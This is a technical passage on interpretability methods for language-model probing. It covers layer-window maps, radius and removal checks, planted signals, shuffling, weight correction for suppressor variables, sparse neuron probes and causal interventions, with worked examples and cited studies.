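The researcher remakes the map from the same activations at three or more radii, including 0, and counts the marked centres at a fixed threshold. If superset informativeness holds, the earlier formulas give 2r + 1 centres for one informative layer, 2r + 1 − d for a joint pattern whose outermost layers are d apart, and k + 2r for k adjacent layers that are each informative alone. Subtracting 2r should leave the same remainder at every radius, which is 1, 1 − d or k respectively.

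Suppose the map marks 5 centres at r = 2, layers 10 to 14. Subtracting 2r from the number of marked centres leaves 5 − 4 = 1 at this radius and 11 − 10 = 1 at the larger one, which fits one informative layer. Both stretches are centred on layer 12, so that layer is the likely source.

Now suppose that the map still marks layers 7 to 17 at r = 2. The remainders are 1 at r = 5 and 7 at r = 2, so a single layer cannot explain both maps. Eleven consecutive informative layers don't fit either if one is enough for a window to pass, because they would mark 15 centres at r = 2 and 21 at r = 5. But the probe might average the layers in its window and pass when at least half of them carry the label. If layers 7 to 17 carry it, a window centred on layer 7 passes because just over half of its layers carry the label, and one centred on layer 6 fails because just under half do. The map then marks the same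 11 centres at every radius up to 5.

| Signal | r = 0 | r = 2 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 alone | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Layers 12 and 13, joint | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Layers 12 and 13, each informative alone | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Layers 7 to 17, each informative alone, joined | 11 | 15 | 21 |
| Layers 7 to 17, each informative alone, averaged | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Layers 30 to 32, each informative alone, joined | 3 | 5 | 8 |

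The last row shows why two radii may not be enough. The marked region around a signal at the end of the model can grow in only one direction, and at r = 2 it has as many centres as the region around a single layer in the middle. The first three rows also differ so little that one wrong test result could hide the differences. A map that always displays the 11 highest-scoring centres will have 11 marks at any radius, whatever the signal.

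*Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping* illustrates the check on a brain scan. Volunteers rested or tapped their fingers in a scanner with 0.75 mm voxels, and the researchers mapped one volunteer's data with searchlights of 3, 5 and 7 mm. One informative voxel would mark 257 centres at 3 mm and about 3,400 at 7 mm. At the two larger radii, many voxels in white matter, where little signal is expected, had some of the highest accuracies. Neither of these two maps had a significant result after correction for multiple tests, however, so a researcher who counted only corrected marks would have seen the marked area disappear instead of grow.

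### Test each unit alone

The map at r = 0 is the only one without overlapping windows. For a fair comparison, the researcher tunes a separate probe for each layer and tests it on the same held-out sentences as the window probes. If the 11-centre stretch is an artifact of layer 12, only layer 12 passes, and no window scores clearly higher than layer 12 alone. If layers 7 to 17 all carry the label, all eleven pass.

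A layer that fails when tested alone may still contribute to a joint pattern. In the second simulation by Viswanathan and colleagues, for example, one voxel contained only noise but helped to cancel the noise in another. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls such a variable a suppressor.

A unit can also pass without being special. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. A probe worked well on a separate grammar benchmark using only about 10 selected neurons, 0.01% of the total across all layers. Probes on random sets of the same size also did better than chance, though the selected neurons' advantage over random sets grew as the sets got smaller. When the signal is this widespread,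 the researcher should compare each marked unit with random units from elsewhere in the model.

### Remove the centre of each window

For every marked window, the researcher drops the central layer, trains a new probe on the other 2r layers, and tests it at the same threshold. This is a smaller version of Etzel and colleagues' confirmatory test, which removes whole clusters. If layer 12 is the only source, the new probe fails in the window centred on layer 12 and passes in the other 10, which shows that the central layer was not the source of the mark in those 10 windows.

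Accuracy also holds without the central layer when both that layer and a neighbour carry the label, so the removal test is most useful together with the single-layer result.

| | Accuracy holds without the layer | Accuracy collapses without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer passes alone | One of several copies | Only source in the window |
| Layer fails alone | Probably marked because of a neighbour | Necessary part of a joint pattern |

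This distinguishes two cases that the radius check could separate only at r = 0. If layers 11 and 12 are informative only together, and so are layers 12 and 13, the map at every radius from 1 upwards is identical to the one produced when layer 12 is informative alone. Removing layer 12 from its own window causes a collapse in both cases, but layer 12 passes alone only in the second. The table would still misclassify layer 11 in the first case. Layer 11 fails alone, and removing it from its own window at r = 2 does no harm because layers 12 and 13 remain, so it looks like a bystander although it belongs to a pair.

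In the residual stream, where later layers keep what earlier ones wrote, accuracy will hold almost everywhere. The check works better on layer outputs.

### Plant a signal

The researcher can also measure the window's effect directly. The first step is to shuffle the labels across sentences so that nothing in the stored activations predicts them. The researcher then picks one layer and one random direction, and moves each sentence's vector in that layer a small step forwards along that direction if its new label is "plural" and backwards if it is "singular". The step should be just large enough for a probe on this layer alone to do as well as a probe on the best single layer in the real data. The researcher then makes the map exactly as before.

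If the label is planted in one layer in the middle of the model, a probe that joins the layers in each window and has enough data will produce a map with 5 marked centres at r = 2 and 11 at r = 5. A real map with as many marked centres is therefore no evidence that more than one layer carries the label. *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping* measures performance in such tests by precision, the share of marked units that are informative, and sensitivity, the share of informative units that are marked. For the planted layer, sensitivity is 100% at both radii, but precision is only 20% at r = 2 and 9% at r = 5.

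With the averaging probe, one planted layer makes up only a fifth or an eleventh of a window, so the map shows nothing at either radius. One layer of that strength could not have produced the constant 11-centre stretch. Planting a signal can also show that wide windows dilute it. In the earlier example with 800 training sentences, even a strong signal in layer 12 disappeared from the wider maps, so a blank map there would have been weak evidence that the signal was absent.

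A signal planted in stored activations stays in its layer, while a real one may spread to later layers. To include this spread, the researcher can add the signal while the model is running. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers perturbed the activations of OLMo language models as the models read short lists of sentences. It warns that artificial perturbations differ from the computations of a model running normally. The same caution applies to a planted label, which may have a simpler shape than a real concept.

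### Shuffle the order of the units

For the last check, the researcher shuffles the layers into one random order for all sentences and slides the window over the shuffled list, without running the model again. After repeating this with about 100 different orders, the researcher compares the typical shuffled map with the original.

When the layers are shuffled, a cluster caused by one layer remains, because the map marks the layers around layer 12 wherever it lands. At r = 5, this gives a single run of about 10 centres on average, slightly fewer than 11 because some orders put layer 12 near an end. For the constant 11-centre map, shuffling scatters the eleven informative layers, so they make up half of the layers in only a few windows, and the averaging probe marks only about 4 centres on average.

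Other signals can mark more centres when the layers are shuffled. At r = 2, five adjacent layers that are each informative alone mark one run of 9 centres in the original order, but about 19 centres, usually in several runs, in a random order. Two adjacent layers that are informative only together mark 4 centres in the original order and none in 76% of random orders, because they are then too far apart to fit in one window. Cox and Rogers saw a related effect when they dispersed the informative units of their artificial network.

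If a cluster breaks up when the layers are shuffled, the informative layers were close together in the model, but this does not show that they work together. If the cluster survives, the cause could be a single informative layer or chance, since falsely marked windows form runs in any order. The original order of neurons is arbitrary, so shuffling them usually produces another map of the same kind. Clusters that regularly break up in a neuron map would suggest that the numbering is meaningful, as in a topographic network.

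### Feature weight mapping

Instead of correcting for the window, a researcher can do without one. Feature weight mapping, the method proposed in *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping*, trains one classifier on the whole brain and maps the weight it gives to each voxel:

1. Reduce the data from 30 trials to 29 principal components, the independent directions in which the trials differ.
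2. Train a linear support vector machine on these components.
3. Convert its weights back into one weight per voxel.
4. Repeat with shuffled labels, then keep the voxels with unusually large weights that also form unusually large clusters.

Each weight belongs to one voxel, so a strong voxel doesn't automatically mark its neighbours. The weight's sign shows which way the voxel moves the classifier's decision. For each shuffle, the method trains one classifier instead of one per voxel, so the permutations ran 5,000 to 30,000 times faster than for the searchlight.

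In the finger-tapping data, the largest weights lay mostly in grey matter, and the method found parietal and frontal regions that the searchlight missed. In the earlier simulation with planted blocks, the method's precision was close to 100% in most cases after correction for multiple tests. Its sensitivity never exceeded 90%, while the searchlight's could reach 100%. Without correction, the searchlight was more precise than the method only for the thickest blocks at lenient thresholds.

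The simulation was favourable to feature weight mapping in one respect, because its noise was almost independent from voxel to voxel and the classifier had little shared noise to subtract. Real brains and transformers have a lot of shared noise, which makes the weights misleading.

### Why a unit without signal can get a large weight

A classifier's weights both collect signal and cancel noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. The first averages +1.5 under one condition and −1.5 under the other. The second averages zero under both and so contains no information about the condition. The noise in the two channels has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, so when one channel is too high the other tends to be too low.

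The best linear classifier uses x₁ + 2x₂, which gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The reason is that this sum has a noise variance of

1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42,

down from 1.02 for the first channel alone. The difference between the conditions is 3 either way, so accuracy rises from 93% to 99%. The weight on the second channel is correct for prediction, but it says nothing about where the signal is.

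The same would happen in the earlier transformer example, where a probe subtracts the residual stream after layer 11 from the stream after layer 12. Layer 11 contains no information about the label, but it gets a weight as large as layer 12's, with the opposite sign. A permutation test would not remove this weight. In simulations by Haufe and colleagues, classifiers consistently gave large weights to a corner of the grid that contained only a distracting signal, and these weights would have passed a significance test.

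They offer a correction for linear classifiers, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the two-channel example, using the noise covariance, the second entry becomes

−0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0,

and the first stays positive. (The difference between the conditions adds only to the first entry.) The corrected values, called an activation pattern, show how strongly each unit varies with the classifier's output. In the simulations, the correlation with the true pattern was between 0.44 and 0.76 for raw weights and between 0.96 and 0.99 for activation patterns.

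For a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares, the correction produces an activation pattern proportional to the covariance between each unit and the label, which the researcher could compute one unit at a time without a classifier. The whole-model probe then predicts better than the single units, but it does not locate the signal any better. The correction also doesn't make an inaccurate probe's pattern reliable, so Haufe and colleagues recommend checking the probe's accuracy on held-out data before interpreting the pattern.

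Another problem is that weights depend on the scale of their inputs. *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations*, which applies the correction to scalp electrodes, notes that electrodes with large voltage changes can get small weights and vice versa. Similarly, multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 would divide its weight by 10 in an unpenalised probe without changing any prediction.

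More elaborate explanation methods may have these problems too. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), the scores from several popular gradient-based methods reduce to the weights when the model is linear. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many methods on data with a known answer and found that they often did poorly when suppressors were present. A researcher who plants a signal to test such a method should therefore plant a suppressor too.

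### Sparse probing

Haufe and colleagues argue that restricting a classifier to a few units doesn't generally exclude suppressors, because a sparse classifier can keep a suppressor that is useful. In their simulations, sparse weights matched the true pattern less well than weights with an ordinary penalty on size. Sparse probes are still popular for finding neurons because they don't depend on neuron order.

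In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most k neurons from a layer. With k = 1, this amounts to a neuron map at r = 0 that keeps only the best neuron. With larger k, the probe can combine neurons from anywhere in the layer. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since a layer of 10,240 neurons has about 52 million pairs. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the classes. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best subset of these. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated.

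Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. Some features, such as whether a text is in French, seemed to have a dedicated neuron, mostly in the middle layers. Early layers more often represented a feature through several neurons that each responded to many unrelated things. The researchers warn that the result depends on the examples. If a probe for politicians is trained only on politicians' names and random words, it may find a neuron for people in general. They also say that conclusive claims about neurons with a single meaning are not yet possible.

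*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) also points out that a good score may come from a good choice of neurons or from a good classifier that makes the most of a mediocre choice. It therefore tests each ranking of neurons with two classifiers, at least one of which was not used to produce the ranking.

#### Whether the same neurons return

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested a claim that a few neurons reveal when a model is making up an answer. They trained sparse probes on all 348,160 feed-forward neurons of Gemma 3 4B. On biomedical questions, a probe using just 8 neurons ranked a false answer above a true one 97% of the time.

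Localization held up less well. Of 22 selected neurons across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in magnitude with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. If two neurons are near-copies and one is enough, a sparse probe's choice between them is more or less arbitrary. Cavus and colleagues retrained the probe on resampled data and measured the overlap between selections as the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appeared in at least one of the two sets. The overlap averaged 0.45 to 0.69. For two sets of 10 neurons, 0.47 means that about 6 are the same. Agreement was even lower with a probe whose penalty spreads weight over correlated neurons, as at most a quarter of the selected neurons were near the top of its ranking.

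The probes for biomedical questions and for general web questions had no neurons in common, yet the web-question probe ranked biomedical answers correctly 81% of the time without retraining. Both probes seem to read a widespread signal through different neurons.

Some sparse selections are fairly stable. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.67 to 0.76 for neurons that distinguish human from AI-written text. A probe restricted to the 45 to 62 most stable neurons was right 86.5% to 97.2% of the time. Larger selections and training sets that share many examples could explain part of the difference. A researcher can easily measure stability by repeating the selection, and should do so before naming a neuron.

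### Reading a concept and using it

Even if every check points to layer 12 and a probe can decode grammatical number from its output, the model may not use that information to choose its verbs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes Elazar and colleagues' classic test for this. They used a probe to find the direction that carries a property, removed that direction from the model's activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

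Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for whether Gemma-2-9B will answer "True" or "False". They split the activations into 16,384 learned features and ranked these twice, by their alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements, removing features that ranked high in both flipped 12.2%, against 8.5% for those that ranked high only for the probe, so the probe-only features also had some effect on the model's answers.

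A probe can also read a variable long before the model measurably uses it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, examined six sizes of Pythia at eight stages of training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from step 1,000 at every size. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, and in four of the other five it made the answer worse.

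This is good evidence that an accurate probe does not necessarily provide a way to steer the model. It is weaker evidence that the model ignores the variable, because the best direction for reading a signal is often not the direction in which the signal varies. In the two-channel example, the probe reads along (1, 2), but the conditions differ along (1, 0), so a push along the probe's direction would mostly change the second channel, which does not differ between the conditions. Xun likewise presents the null results as a test of the assumption that a good reading direction is also a good writing direction.

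Intervening on a location gives further evidence that the output depends on it, provided that the same change elsewhere has less effect. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) selected the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. Units that the method found more consistently did not have significantly larger effects, so consistency is a poor guide to causal importance.

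The random control matters most when effects are small. Cavus and colleagues found that silencing their hallucination neurons lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. The first drop was statistically significant, but the reported test compared the silenced model with the intact one, not with the random control.

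A failed intervention is also hard to interpret when other units carry the same information. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), silencing any one of the five top-ranked neurons changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points. Silencing all five lowered it by 2.0 points overall and by 8.3 on questions about identifying objects, while silencing five random neurons had no effect. To account for such redundancy, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends intervening on several directions at once when a single direction has no effect. In BAGEL, one of its two models, intervening on several directions still had no selective effect, although a probe could read the information.

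For the map of grammatical number, the researcher could replace the output of layer 12 with its value from a sentence with the opposite number, as in single-layer patching, and see whether the model changes its verb. The same replacement at the other ten marked layers would serve as a control. If only layer 12 has an effect, the other marks probably came from the window. But the verb would also change if layer 12 merely wrote the number and layer 15 used it. To test for this, the researcher would have to change what layer 15 reads from layer 12 and leave every other layer's input unchanged.
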